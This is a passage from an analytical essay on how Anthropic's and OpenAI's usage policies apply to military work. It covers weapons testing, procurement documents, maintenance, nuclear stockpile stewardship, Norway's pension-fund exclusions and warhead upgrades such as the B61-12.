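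| Analyse flight-test data | Prohibited as testing; the changes that follow are also design or modification | Very likely prohibited, since testing is normally part of development |
| Schedule the assembly line | Probably prohibited as help with producing weapons | Probably prohibited, if "development" has its broad sense |

Writing a missile's guidance code counts as weapons development even if the manufacturer runs it only in a simulator, because the software is still meant to steer a weapon. An engineer who checks every line before installing it reduces the risk of a mistake but doesn't change the code's purpose. A general routine for tracking an object on camera becomes guidance code only when the engineer connects it to the missile's steering. After that, it counts even if it also has civilian uses.

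If the army asked for a summary of the flight-test data only to decide whether to reject the missile, the link to design would be weaker than in the manufacturer's case, but the word "test" in Anthropic's policy would still cover the request. An explanation of what an accelerometer measures would count as general science, even if the person asking were reading the flight log at the time.

The schedule is the least certain of the three. If the user gives Claude the missile's assembly steps and asks for the quickest way to complete 200 missiles, the output is a plan for producing weapons, which the ordinary meaning of Anthropic's rule covers. If a software company asks for a better scheduling method and sells the resulting program to both missile and washing-machine factories, the company has not produced a weapon. But the missile factory can buy the program, enter its own figures and get nearly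 the same plan without asking Claude for anything.

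## Does writing requirements and contracts count?

Before a factory can schedule missile production, an army has to decide what it wants and sign a contract. The paperwork for one purchase can run to hundreds of pages, and much of it would be the same if the army were buying furniture. But a few pages specify how far the missile must fly and what it must destroy, and engineers design the missile to meet those requirements.

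### What each document settles

| Document | What it is | What it can fix about the missile | What else it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of need | An account of something the forces can't do now | The kind of target and roughly how far away it is | Urgency, likely cost |
| Performance requirement | Figures that any proposed weapon has to meet | Range, accuracy, weight, the armour it must penetrate | The date by which the army wants it |
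| Solicitation | The invitation to bid | The specification and the criteria for choosing a winner | Deadlines, page limits, payment terms |
| Evaluation of bids | A comparison of the offers | Which of the competing designs goes ahead | Price, each bidder's record, missing forms |
| Contract | The binding agreement | The specification the manufacturer must meet | Quantities, payments, delivery dates |
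| Amendment | A later change to the contract | A new range or warhead, if the specification changes | More missiles, a later delivery date |

The performance requirement does the most to determine a weapon's properties. It usually leaves the method open, so rival firms can choose different motors, but if the army asks for a missile that reaches 40 kilometres, no firm can offer one that reaches only 30. The criteria in a solicitation can have a similar effect. If the army gives extra credit for range, bidders have a reason to offer more than the minimum.

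Even a deadline can limit what engineers put into a weapon. Inside Defense describes a US Air Force notice for the Counter-Air Missile Program, a planned weapon against airborne missiles. The Air Force asks for "an affordable, open system, modular, and highly producible ground-launched capability", and wants bidders to use mature technology so that the prototype can fly soon.

But some very large contracts settle almost nothing about how a weapon works. *Accelerating the Edge* (Groom, 2025) lists US Army Contracting Command purchases that include a $9.8 billion contract for nearly 2,000 Patriot missiles and an $8.1 billion contract for more than 14,000 guided rockets. Both were for existing designs, so the paperwork presumably dealt mostly with quantities, prices and delivery.

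American officials call a contract amendment a "modification", even when it only moves a delivery date and leaves the missile unchanged. This could confuse someone reading Anthropic's ban on modifying weapons.

### How the Pentagon uses AI for this work

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI tools, opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. ChatGPT and Grok joined it on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon has cleared all three models for sensitive but unclassified material, which probably keeps the most detailed weapon requirements off the platform for now. That may change, because James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, has said the department will extend such models to its secret and top-secret networks.

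According to Mazol's figures from 22 September, reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026), 1.7 million of the department's roughly 3 million personnel had used the platform, and about half a million used generative AI nearly every day. Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a weekly figure from another senior official that exceeded Mazol's total. Mazol's count may have been out of date, since Fortune (2026) had already reported 1.7 million at the start of the month. Neither figure shows how many people write requirements or contracts. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (The Next Web, 2026) describes the work on the platform as mostly administrative.

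Some of that work is contracting. *418th Contracting Support Brigade using AI to streamline contract support* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes three AI agents that the Army brigade has run on GenAI.mil since April 2026. One produces market research reports, another writes performance work statements (descriptions of the results a contractor must deliver), and the third reviews those statements. The brigade's parent command buys food and base services, among other things. The Army is also piloting Army MAX, a separate platform for buying services. According to *ACC is changing how it buys AI services* (Urbaniak, 2026), the platform's AI checks a unit's requirement, flags missing documents, helps build the solicitation and posts it on the government's contracting website.

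The largest published time saving comes from tools for "acquisition requirement packages", the documents that show what the government is buying and how the purchase complies with the law. Christ (2026), in *Army AI prototypes speed up acquisition, enable faster capability delivery*, reports that such a tool can cut the work from weeks to hours, and sometimes to minutes. The evidence is thin, because at the time of the report the Army had used a prototype for only two supply contracts, apparently for IT, and Christ gives no error rate.

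The Army has a tool for evaluating bids, called FAST TRACK, that compares proposals with the solicitation and drafts findings for the evaluators. Groom writes that it is not a language model. The Defense Standardization Program's *Demystifying GenAI.mil for Standards Research* (2026) proposes a similar tool for GenAI.mil, an agent that would check a contractor's technical proposal against MIL-STD-810H, a military standard for testing whether equipment can withstand conditions such as heat and vibration.

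In 2025 Lieutenant General Karl Gingrich said the Army was in the early stages of using a language model to write requirements documents and fit them together with existing ones (ExecutiveGov, *DCS G-8 Karl Gingrich on How the Army Wants to Use AI*, 2025). The Army also uses AI to find outdated or redundant requirements, including ones for weapons (McMiler, *US Army Taps AI to Streamline Acquisition Requirements*, 2025).

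*RAIMOND Requirements AI for Military Operational Needs Development* describes a more ambitious project, in which language models research and draft capabilities-based assessments (studies of what the forces need to do and where they fall short). Prompting alone produced documents that were too short and shallow to pass official review. The researchers aimed to use more context and a workflow of several AI agents to produce drafts that were about 80% ready, which experts would then finish. The Pentagon has since replaced the requirements process they built the project for, but officials still have to research and write requirements under the new one.

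### Office work or the first act of design?

The case for treating all this as office work is that the same people do it in the same way for every kind of purchase. According to GovCIO Media's *How Army Contracting Command is Using AI in Acquisition*, Army Contracting Command buys everything from office supplies to advanced weapons. A late-delivery clause works the same way for all of them. Help with such a clause saves officials time but doesn't teach anyone how to build a missile. An armed group that wants a rocket also doesn't need a solicitation that complies with American procurement law.

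This argument works for most of the pages but not for the performance requirement. A range of 40 kilometres largely determines how much propellant the missile needs, which affects its size, its weight and which truck can carry it. Whoever chooses that figure makes one of the first design decisions, even if they have never designed a missile.

Software teams in the Pentagon already treat requirements this way. Code.mil's *Requirements Engineering Play* advises teams that use AI for requirements to keep those requirements under version control, have people validate them, and make them traceable. The definition of development in US export rules, which includes design concepts, supports the same view.

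Writing down a required figure does not by itself advance a weapon. The cell in Yemen wanted a ballistic missile with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and specifying that range brought it no closer to having one. The useful help is in choosing the figure, which means comparing the enemy's likely positions with the motor's performance, the launcher's capacity and the cost. A model that does this analysis is doing engineering work, but if an officer has already settled on 40 kilometres and wants the figure put into the standard template, the work is clerical.

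The package tools that Christ describes can carry one change through hundreds of pages. If an official changes a missile's specified range from 40 kilometres to 60, such a tool could update the figure everywhere. That is still clerical work, because the official made the decision and the tool only copied it. But in the RAIMOND project, the models did research as well as drafting, so a reviewer couldn't assume that people had already made the important choices.

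It can be hard to tell from the text alone which of the two kinds of help a model gave. Slides from SERC (2025), a university research centre that works for the Pentagon, describe an exercise in which models, including Claude, wrote part of a capability document for an armed ground robot. One passage, which viewers had to attribute to a person or a model, refers to "modular weapon systems" and "sustained joint force lethality". The phrase about lethality fits either kind of help. But the passage also mentions controlling the robot beyond the operator's line of sight, a feature engineers would have to build. A model that added this feature unasked would have helped to specify a weapon. The prompt on one slide told the model to use "the information provided", which suggests that the feature came from the researchers.

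Clerical help can make an army stronger. Patrick Colleran, who directs acquisition management at the Army office behind the package tool, told Christ that the Army would need "a lot of stuff quickly" if it had to fight at short notice, and that faster contracts would help. The same reasoning would apply to payroll, because soldiers fight less well when they aren't paid. A rule against developing weapons needs to require a closer connection to the weapon, because otherwise it would prohibit helping armies in any way.

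Human review doesn't determine whether the work counts either. As with guidance code, checking a requirement catches mistakes but doesn't change what the requirement is for. Colleran said the Army was not removing people from the process, and guidance on DVIDS, the US military's media service, sets a goal of producing drafts that are 70% to 90% complete, which a professional then finishes.

### A ban on procurement and a product for procurement offices

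OpenAI's public ban on weapons procurement was already in force in February 2026, when the company announced that ChatGPT would join the Pentagon's platform. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) lists "Drafting and reviewing procurement and contracting materials" among the tasks the product is intended to support.

The ban and the announcement would be consistent if the military used ChatGPT only to buy things other than weapons. The announcement doesn't mention buying weapons, and the Army's published examples mostly involve IT and services. But OpenAI wrote that the platform's safeguards support "all lawful uses", and an army can lawfully buy missiles. It would be odd to expect contracting offices that buy both rockets and catering to use the drafting tool only for the catering.

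A better explanation is that the government has different terms, under the kind of exception OpenAI can grant to partners. OpenAI's principles for national security partnerships list the government uses it won't support: mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions and uses of force without appropriate human judgement, and evasion of the law or oversight. The list doesn't include designing or buying weapons. The Pentagon therefore probably has an exemption for weapons procurement, by contract or in practice, but OpenAI's published documents don't expressly grant one.

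OpenAI's public policy could still limit the evaluation of bids, because it forbids automating high-stakes actions without human review in several fields, including national security. An agent could draft a comparison of bids for an official, but it might break this rule if it awarded a missile contract by itself. The Army also has reason to be cautious, since an official who had to defend a decision would want to be able to explain it. Breaking Defense noted that losing bidders often protest in its report on an earlier Army deal with Ask Sage, whose technology was advertised for tasks such as "down-selecting bidders".

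Contractors can use GenAI.mil, but if a missile manufacturer writes its bid with an ordinary ChatGPT account, only the public terms apply. The bid is also likely to contain more design work than the army's solicitation.

Because Anthropic forbids only illicit purchases of conventional weapons, a ministry can use Claude to draft ordinary contract terms for a lawful purchase. This is the better rule for payment terms and delivery dates, which contain no information about how to make a weapon. But OpenAI's broader wording is more practical in one respect, because the company doesn't have to decide whether a buyer is acting lawfully. That can be hard to judge, as it was in the Russian procurement case.

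### The range requirement and the payment schedule

Suppose an army official with an ordinary account and no special terms asks a model to write the requirement that the truck-launched missile must reach 40 kilometres, and to give the reasons. If the model has to find the reasons, it must consider why 30 kilometres would be too short and whether 50 would make the missile too heavy for its truck. Anthropic's policy probably prohibits this as designing a weapon, since range is part of how the missile delivers force. If the official supplies the figure and the reasons and wants only a clearer sentence, the request is much easier to defend as editing. OpenAI's policy probably prohibits both requests, because the document is part of buying a weapon even if editing it isn't development.

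The same official then asks for a draft of the contract's payment schedule, with a fifth of the price due on signature and the rest as batches of missiles arrive. The same percentages could apply to a purchase of non-military goods. Anthropic's policy doesn't prohibit this request, so it is permitted if the purchase is lawful. Read literally, OpenAI's policy prohibits it, although drafting a payment schedule is not part of developing a weapon.

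A payment schedule can also influence the design if the army offers a bonus for every kilometre of range beyond 40. Writing out a bonus officials have already agreed on is still clerical work, but calculating how large it must be to persuade the manufacturer to build a 60-kilometre missile is a way of choosing the missile's range.

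## Does maintenance count, and should sustaining existing arsenals be exempt?

An army may have to maintain a missile for decades after delivery. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI expressly exempts maintenance in its published policy, although Anthropic's list of forbidden activities has no verb for ordinary repair. One could argue for an express exemption because maintenance only preserves existing weapons, or against one because those weapons would soon stop working without it.

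### Manuals, faults and spare parts

Language models are useful in workshops mainly because maintenance manuals are long. A technician with a fault code has to find the right procedure among thousands of pages and check that it applies to that version of the machine. A model can search all the documents at once and suggest the likely fault.

Meta publicised this use when it promoted its open-weight Llama models to the American military in November 2024. Meta's policy chief, Nick Clegg, quoted in Fortune (2024), wrote that the software company Oracle was adapting Llama to "synthesize aircraft maintenance documents" so that technicians could diagnose problems faster and more accurately. By September 2025, according to Meta (2025), dozens of firms were using Llama in tools for the military and intelligence agencies. Amazon Web Services and the data company Snowflake were also extending the armed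 forces' access to Llama on highly sensitive networks.

Clegg's description doesn't specify whether Oracle's aircraft carried weapons, and the software would work much the same if they didn't. Textron Aviation, which makes Cessna and Beechcraft planes, built a similar assistant with OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft's *Textron Aviation enhances maintenance efficiency with Azure AI* (2025), the assistant searches 60,000 pages of maintenance documents, and Textron Aviation hopes it will shorten the time aircraft spend in the workshop. *At Great Cost* (2025), a study by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, includes Textron Aviation's parent company among its 24 nuclear weapons companies. A rule against weapons work should still let Cessna mechanics use the assistant, because they aren't working on weapons.

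Software for managing spare parts is harder to separate from other stages of the lifecycle. BAE Systems, a British arms manufacturer, helps the US Air Force maintain the Minuteman III, an intercontinental nuclear missile. In September 2025, Govini, which sells software for defence purchasing, announced a fourth year of work with BAE on the missile (Govini, 2025). Govini markets its product for production and modernisation as well as for supply chains and sustainment. A customer could use the same parts database to find a replacement valve or to plan a new version of the missile.

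How the model uses a manual also matters. It may show the technician an approved page, rewrite that page more clearly, or propose a repair that isn't in the manual. Proposing a new repair can amount to design. If a valve's original supplier has closed, for example, someone has to choose a substitute and work out whether it can withstand the same heat and pressure. Proposing a repair is also the riskiest of the three uses, because the model's diagnosis can be plausible but wrong.

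### Repairing the vehicle and repairing the weapon

Much of an army's maintenance has nothing to do with how its weapons work. The truck that carries the hypothetical missile needs tyres, brakes and oil like any other truck. Under a parts test, repairing a fighter aircraft's ejection seat is not weapons work because the seat protects the pilot, but repairing its radar may be because the radar helps to aim.

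Campaigners against nuclear weapons have had to draw a similar line. The 2015 edition of PAX's *Don't Bank on the Bomb*, a study of nuclear weapons producers, counted missiles and their launch equipment as key components of a nuclear arsenal but left out submarines, bombers and fighter planes. PAX acknowledged that any definition has "debatable grey areas" and chose one that it could apply consistently.

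That line has been hard to keep. In June 2026 the campaign's website, Don't Bank on the Bomb, listed the engineering company Babcock among nuclear weapons producers and described its support for the "maintenance and modernization" of Britain's nuclear-armed submarines. The entry also mentions subcontracted work, so the submarines may not be the only reason for the listing. Still, a campaigner would understandably count the submarine work, because a submarine that can't leave port is much less of a threat.

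If everything a weapon depends on counts, the list never ends, because the submarine also needs a crew and the crew needs food. A parts test avoids this problem. Anthropic's phrase "weapons functionalities" would cover the mechanism that ignites the missile's motor, but Anthropic would still have to decide whether its policy forbids repairing that mechanism.

### Nuclear stockpile stewardship

The distinction between vehicle and weapon doesn't help with nuclear warheads, because the warhead being repaired is itself the weapon. Stockpile stewardship is the work of keeping warheads safe and reliable without setting any off. The explosives, plastics and metals inside a warhead change with age, so engineers take samples, look for damage, replace parts and use computer simulations to judge whether the weapon would still work.

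US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, describes two parts of sustaining the nuclear stockpile in its account of the Nuclear Weapons Council, a group of senior officials. Engineers extend the life of warheads by reusing, refurbishing or replacing components. Scientists assess the ageing stockpile and certify its "safety and effectiveness without underground testing". Replacing a seal with an identical one is clearly maintenance, but certification is closer to weapons science because people who can predict how an old warhead will explode know a good deal about designing a new one.

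The British equivalent, the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), openly combines the two. In a passage that Norwegian officials quoted in 2012, AWE described its role as maintaining the warheads for Trident, Britain's submarine-launched missile, and keeping the ability to produce a successor. It said its work covered the whole life cycle, from initial concept to disposal. An AI model that helped AWE's scientists understand an ageing component would also help preserve the knowledge they would need for the next warhead.

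American weapons scientists already use a commercial model. In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), which designed the first atomic bombs, announced that OpenAI would install its reasoning models on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. In August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that Venado had moved to a classified network and was running OpenAI's o3. Researchers from the other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, share the machine, and OpenAI names both laboratories as partners too.

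Descriptions of this work vary considerably. OpenAI calls it "scientific and technical research". NNSA (2025), the agency responsible for the American warhead stockpile, calls it "national security research". Gizmodo quoted a statement that the partnership would focus on "reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons worldwide", and its list of intended uses began with treating and preventing disease. ExchangeMonitor, a nuclear industry trade publication, said in *Los Alamos launches OpenAI models on Venado supercomputer* (2025) that the research was for "the nation's nuclear weapons stockpile".

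These descriptions could all be true, since a weapons laboratory also studies diseases and ways to detect smuggled uranium. "Securing" weapons might mean better locks and inventories. But ExchangeMonitor's description fits stewardship much better, and stewardship would be an obvious use for a model on a classified computer shared by the three weapons laboratories. The general terms OpenAI and the government use don't rule out stewardship, but a reader who saw only those terms might not think of it.

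If OpenAI's models help with stewardship, the laboratories must be exempt, by contract or in practice, from the company's public ban on developing nuclear weapons. OpenAI probably also has less control over its models at the laboratories than under its agreement with the Pentagon, which keeps the models in the cloud under classifiers that OpenAI runs.

Under Anthropic's public policy, a laboratory with an ordinary Claude account would get little help maintaining nuclear weapons. The policy's item on nuclear weapons doesn't mention maintenance, but making a replacement part for a warhead is production, and certifying the warhead is at least arguably testing. Some refurbishment, such as the programme for the B61-12 bomb, goes well beyond repair.

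### A Norwegian rule that counts upkeep

Investors have also had to decide whether a company that maintains nuclear weapons is in the weapons business. Norway's government pension fund, which invests the country's oil revenue, has given an unusually detailed answer because its ethics council publishes its reasons. In *世界最大主权基金或解除对涉核武企业投资限制*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Hui (2026) puts the fund's value at about $2.3 trillion.

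The rule grew out of a scandal over landmines. In 1999 Norwegians learned that the fund owned part of a Singaporean company that made landmines, although Norway had campaigned for the treaty banning them. In 2004 the government adopted general ethical guidelines that kept the fund out of companies that produce weapons whose normal use may violate fundamental humanitarian principles. The documents behind the guidelines referred to companies that "develop and produce key components for nuclear weapons", and neither passage mentioned maintenance.

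The fund's Council on Ethics interpreted the rule to cover maintenance of existing nuclear weapons and some testing of new ones, according to an article for Abolition Forum by Gro Nystuen, who chaired the council. The council treated upgrade and renewal programmes as a continuous production process, equivalent to making the key components. The rule also covered intercontinental missiles that serve only to deliver nuclear warheads, but not aircraft, ships and submarines that can also carry conventional weapons. It did not cover companies that only ran the general infrastructure at a warhead site.

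The Council on Ethics' *Recommendation on the Exclusion of the companies The Babcock & Wilcox Co* (2012) covers a company that ran two American plants, Y-12 and Pantex, where warheads were maintained and upgraded. The council recommended excluding Babcock & Wilcox, reasoning that the upgrades were "a prerequisite for keeping the nuclear weapons operational". It also recommended excluding Jacobs Engineering, which owned a third of the company that operated AWE. In March 2016 it recommended excluding BAE. According to The Independent's *World's largest wealth fund pulls out of BAE systems over nuclear weapons*, BAE insisted that it did not provide or manufacture nuclear weapons. The council replied that production or upgrading can apply to "something that others have developed".

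"A prerequisite for keeping the nuclear weapons operational" would be too broad as a general definition, because it would include electricity, and the council did not exclude companies for general services at the site. Its decisions make more sense as a rule about work on the warhead or its dedicated missile. They also concern weapons that the council thought nobody could use without violating humanitarian principles. An AI company could accept the council's reasoning about warheads and still let an army use its AI to help repair an ordinary anti-tank missile.

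The rule's future is now uncertain. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026), in force since 7 November 2025, still list nuclear weapons as a concern. But the Council on Ethics now only passes information about the companies involved to Norges Bank, the central bank, which may raise the matter as a shareholder. The council can recommend lifting an old exclusion, but its *Annual Report 2025* confirms that it no longer advises on new ones. Earlier exclusions stand until the bank revokes them, and Hui lists Boeing and Airbus among the companies affected.

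On 15 October 2026 a government committee recommended going further by letting the fund invest in nuclear weapons producers in allied nuclear-armed states, according to *Norwegian review recommends opening wealth fund to nuclear weapons producers* from the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN). The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, a former head of NATO, called it a "paradox" that Norway relies on NATO's nuclear weapons while its fund can't invest in the companies that help make them, according to News in English's *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026). The Greens and the Socialist Left, whose votes the government needs for its budget, oppose the change. Hui expects the government to put its conclusions to parliament in spring 2027, after a public consultation.

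The committee's chair, Svein Gjedrem, argued that producing nuclear weapons is ethical if it complies with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop their spread to more countries. The committee therefore didn't need to settle whether maintenance counts as production. If parliament accepts his argument, the fund could own shares in firms that build an ally's warheads as well as those that maintain them.

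### Arguments for an exemption

Supporters of an exemption can start by arguing that repair falls outside the meaning of "development". The invented missile could fly 40 kilometres when it was delivered, and a repair restores that range without making the missile more accurate or more destructive. American export law makes the same distinction in the exemptions that cover repairs but not upgrades.

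This is a good reason not to classify ordinary repair as development, even in the broad sense, but a weaker reason to permit it. Repair adds nothing compared with the missile as delivered, but it adds a working weapon compared with the broken missile the army would otherwise have. A company deciding whether to help should use the second comparison, because that is the difference its model makes.

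Safety is a better reason to exempt maintenance, as it is for some weapons tests. Old propellant can become unstable, and a corroded switch may fire a rocket motor while soldiers are unloading it. They would face this danger even if their country never went to war.

However, the same work often makes a weapon both safer and more ready for use. BAE Systems writes on its page about sustaining the Minuteman III that the missile force must be "safe, secure, and ready to launch". An inspector who finds a cracked motor has prevented an accident, and the mechanic who then replaces it has given the army a usable missile. As with safety tests, a narrow exemption could cover the inspection but not the replacement, since scrapping the missile would also remove the danger.

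Another argument is that refusal disarms nobody. The fund excluded the outsourcing company Serco in 2007 because Serco helped run AWE. When the Council on Ethics (2023) recommended readmitting Serco, the operating company no longer existed and AWE, by then state-owned, had taken the work back. City AM's *Ethical investors pressure Serco to drop UK nuclear weapons bid* reported that Serco had also abandoned plans to compete for contracts with AWE after investors warned that they might have to sell their shares. Britain kept its warheads despite this pressure on Serco.

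An army that can't use Claude to search its manuals has even more alternatives than Britain had. It can download an open-weight model or search the manuals by hand. But the argument from alternatives would also permit weapons design, since a large arms manufacturer has engineers and other software. And it is less convincing for owners who can't ask the manufacturer for help, such as an armed group that has captured a missile or an air force under an arms embargo. A model's diagnosis might determine whether they can use a faulty weapon.

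A company may reasonably treat an army differently from the armed group because the army bought its weapons lawfully. But a lawful government can also commission a new missile, so an argument from lawfulness would exempt far more than upkeep. Gjedrem likewise applied his defence of nuclear weapons to production as well as repair.

Supporters also point out that a manual is ordinary technical writing. Nobody needs to know how a warhead works to number the steps correctly or replace "actuate the fastener" with "turn the screw". This is true of most pages and is the best argument for allowing a model to edit them. But a few pages may explain how to align the camera that finds the target or how to test the circuit that sets off the warhead. Working out those instructions requires understanding the weapon, even if they appear in a maintenance manual.

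### Arguments against

The main objection to an exemption is that maintenance, like building new weapons, increases the number of weapons a military can use. Suppose an air force has 100 combat aircraft, of which 55 are fit to fly on an average day. If better maintenance raises that number to 70, the air force gains 15 usable aircraft. At the old rate, it would need about 27 more aircraft to get the same result.

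A model that searches manuals would probably achieve much less than this. Suppose each aircraft flies for 55 days and then spends 45 days in repair. For 70% of the aircraft to be usable, the workshop would have to cut repair time to about 24 days. If technicians spent a tenth of the repair time finding faults and looking up instructions, and a model eliminated that time, the share of usable aircraft would rise only from 55% to about 58%. The rest of the delay might come from missing parts or too few mechanics. So the objection is right about maintenance as a whole, but how far it applies to a particular AI tool depends on what is keeping the aircraft on the ground.

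Upkeep is also expensive. In early 2025 the US Air Force extended BAE's support contract for its intercontinental missiles by a little over two years, for nearly $1.2 billion (ExchangeMonitor, *USAF awards BAE Systems nearly $1.2 billion extension for ICBM support*, 2025). The previous contract had cost $1.9 billion over almost twelve years. For a weapon that stays in service for decades, upkeep can cost more than the original purchase, so an exemption for sustainment could cover most of a government's spending on it. Cost alone is still a poor reason to forbid AI help with repairs. If AI makes repairs cheaper, the government can spend the savings on new missiles, but it can do the same with savings on catering.

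Life extension raises a more serious problem, because it can preserve an arsenal that would otherwise wear out. A government that has to replace its missiles must persuade taxpayers to pay for new ones, and it may decide it no longer needs so many. If engineers can keep the old missiles going for another twenty years, the government can put off that decision.

But the alternative to an old weapon may be a new one. Sentinel, the American replacement for the Minuteman III, has become so expensive that the Pentagon had to justify continuing with it. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) cited an estimate of $141 billion, 81% above the 2020 figure. The Pentagon's review considered other options, including keeping the Minuteman III in service until about 2070. In that debate, better maintenance was an argument against building a new missile. BAE, however, promises both to keep the old missiles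 ready and to support the transition to Sentinel with no gaps. Whether life extension prolongs an arsenal or replaces a more ambitious programme therefore depends on what the government would have done without it.

Finally, an exemption for upkeep favours states that are already armed. A country with thousands of missiles could use AI to keep them in service, while a neighbour with none could not use it to design its first. Many people would accept this inequality for nuclear weapons, because preventing their spread to more countries is a widely shared aim. The Norwegian committee's proposal goes further by favouring armed states that are allies.

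The inequality is harder to defend for conventional weapons. If a large army invades a small country, the exemption lets AI help the invaders repair their tanks but not help the defenders design a cheap drone to stop them. It might also let AI help the defenders maintain weapons their allies have given them. A rule based on lifecycle stages doesn't distinguish between the two sides, so an AI company that cares which side deserves help would have to consider who its customers are.

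### The pacifist position

Pacifists hold that war is wrong, or at least that people should refuse to take part in it. For them, designing a missile and repairing one differ little morally, since both help soldiers prepare to kill. An exemption for repair would let a company profit from war while claiming to stay out of the arms business.

Opponents of nuclear weapons make a similar argument about them. Susi Snyder, who coordinated the Don't Bank on the Bomb campaign, welcomed further exclusions by the Norwegian fund. In her statement, she described any investment in a company associated with nuclear weapons as "an investment against the survival of humanity". That description would cover investment in a company that only replaces old parts.

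Refusing can also matter to the person who refuses, even when it makes no difference to the weapon. Joseph Rotblat left the American atomic bomb project in 1944. According to *In Memory of Sir Joseph Rotblat* (2005), published by Pugwash, the disarmament organisation he co-founded, he was the only scientist to leave once it was clear that the Nazis were defeated. The others finished the bomb without him, but leaving still mattered because he wanted no further part in the project. He had been willing to help while he thought the bomb had a defensible purpose, so his refusal depended on the weapon's purpose rather than the stage of the work.

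Pacifism gives an AI company no reason to forbid weapons design but permit repair. A pacifist company would refuse all military work, as OpenAI's old ban on "military and warfare" required its customers to do. Anthropic and OpenAI have both accepted military contracts, so neither can justify its present rules by pacifism. They need a reason for treating weapons development as worse than other help to an army. The obvious one is that development increases the number of weapons or what they can do, while ordinary repair does this much less directly.

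### The repair manual

The arguments support only a limited exemption, because sustainment work is too varied to permit as a whole. The exemption would cover safety inspections, help with disposal, and work that returns a lawfully held conventional weapon to its documented condition by an approved method. It would not cover designing substitute parts. Express agreements with governments would govern work on nuclear warheads.

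If the maintenance contractor for the truck-launched missile uses an ordinary account to ask a model to rewrite the repair manual, the public policies can permit the work for some chapters and prohibit it for others.

| What the chapter explains | Anthropic's public policy | OpenAI's public policy |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the truck's brakes | Permitted: the brakes have no weapons functionality | Probably permitted, though a broad reading of "use" could cover it |
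| Replacing the missile's battery by the approved method | Probably permitted, by omission | Uncertain: depends on whether "use" includes upkeep |
| Realigning the camera that finds the target | Doubtful: the camera is a component for operating the weapon | Uncertain, with a stronger case for prohibition |
| Fitting a different battery because nobody makes the original | Doubtful if engineers have already approved it; prohibited if the model has to design it | Probably prohibited if the model has to design it |

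Most of the manual is like the first two chapters, so the task as a whole is better classified as support than as development. Anthropic could give the contractor a firmer answer by adding one sentence to its policy, and OpenAI could resolve the question under its own policy by stating whether servicing a missile counts as using it.

The contractor should be most careful with gaps in the manual. If a page on the camera lacks a measurement and the model supplies one, that addition is an engineering decision about how the missile finds its target, not an edit. A technician in the field might follow the new figure without knowing that no engineer had checked it.

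## When does an upgrade become a new weapon?

Work on a fielded weapon ranges from replacing a part with an identical one to letting the weapon attack targets it previously couldn't reach. Both extremes are easy to classify, but much of the work falls in between because engineers often have to replace a part that is no longer made with a modern one that is better.

The truck-launched missile could go through every step. Replacing its battery with an identical one changes nothing. If the battery's maker has closed, a lighter modern one might increase the range from 40 kilometres to 41 as a side effect. If the army replaces an obsolete camera, the new one might pick out camouflaged vehicles that the old one missed. A motor that takes the missile to 60 kilometres is a deliberate upgrade, and a warhead for attacking bunkers gives it a different role.

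NNSA's *Warhead Modernization* (2024) divides work to modernise American nuclear warheads into four categories. A life extension programme refurbishes warheads to last another 20 to 30 years. An alteration changes the weapon materially without changing its operational capability. In December 2025, for example, NNSA finished an alteration that dealt with ageing in the W88, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles (NNSA, 2025). A modification does change operational capabilities, and a warhead acquisition meets a need that existing warheads cannot.

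These categories can overlap. "Life extension" describes the purpose of a programme and "modification" describes its result, so one programme can be both.

### The B61-12

The B61 is a family of nuclear bombs that American and allied aircraft can drop. The B61-12 replaced four older versions, the B61-3, -4, -7 and -10. NNSA began the programme in 2008 and completed the last bomb in December 2024, at a cost of about $9 billion, according to Breaking Defense's *US completes $9B B61-12 nuclear warhead upgrade* (2025).

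Most of the work on the B61-12 was refurbishment. Hans Kristensen explained in *B61-12*, an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, that engineers would reuse the B61-4's primary (the first stage of the explosion) and remanufacture its secondary (the second stage) and its conventional explosives. They would also fit detonators of a newer design and refurbish or replace the non-nuclear parts. The main addition was a guided tail kit, which replaced the fixed tail and parachute. Unlike older versions, the bomb can be steered and can glide some distance to its target.

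The US government had reasons to call this a life extension. NNSA (2025) says the programme adds at least 20 years to the bomb's service life, and that the bomb's much lower yield offsets its greater accuracy, with "no overall change in military characteristics". The warheads came from older bombs, so the programme did not enlarge the stockpile.

The label also mattered politically because the Obama administration had promised in its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review that it would not develop new warheads and that life extensions would "not support new military missions or provide for new military capabilities". The Arms Control Association's *Obama's NPR* points out that the review did not clearly define a new nuclear weapon. Officials argued that making the B61-12 more accurate was consistent with the promise because its yield would be no higher than that of the bombs it replaced.

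Kristensen's main criticism of the B61-12 was that its tail kit gave an old warhead new military capabilities, though critics' objections are sometimes summed up as a claim that the bomb is a new nuclear weapon. He did call it a "new guided weapon" in passing, but in another analysis for FAS he described the programme as a life extension of the B61-4 with some parts from the other versions and a new tail kit.

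Greater accuracy can make a bomb more likely to severely damage its target without a larger explosion. Kristensen, in *General Confirms Enhanced Targeting Capabilities of B61-12 Nuclear Bomb*, put the usual accuracy of American nuclear bombs in test drops at 110 to 170 metres and estimated about 30 metres for the B61-12. Analysts normally express accuracy as the radius within which half the bombs land. To severely damage a small, strong underground structure in hard rock, a 50-kiloton bomb has to land within about 38 metres of it. If the misses follow the usual bell-shaped scatter, a bomb with an accuracy of 110 metres does that about 8% of the time, and the same 50-kiloton bomb with an accuracy of 30 metres does it about 66% of the time.

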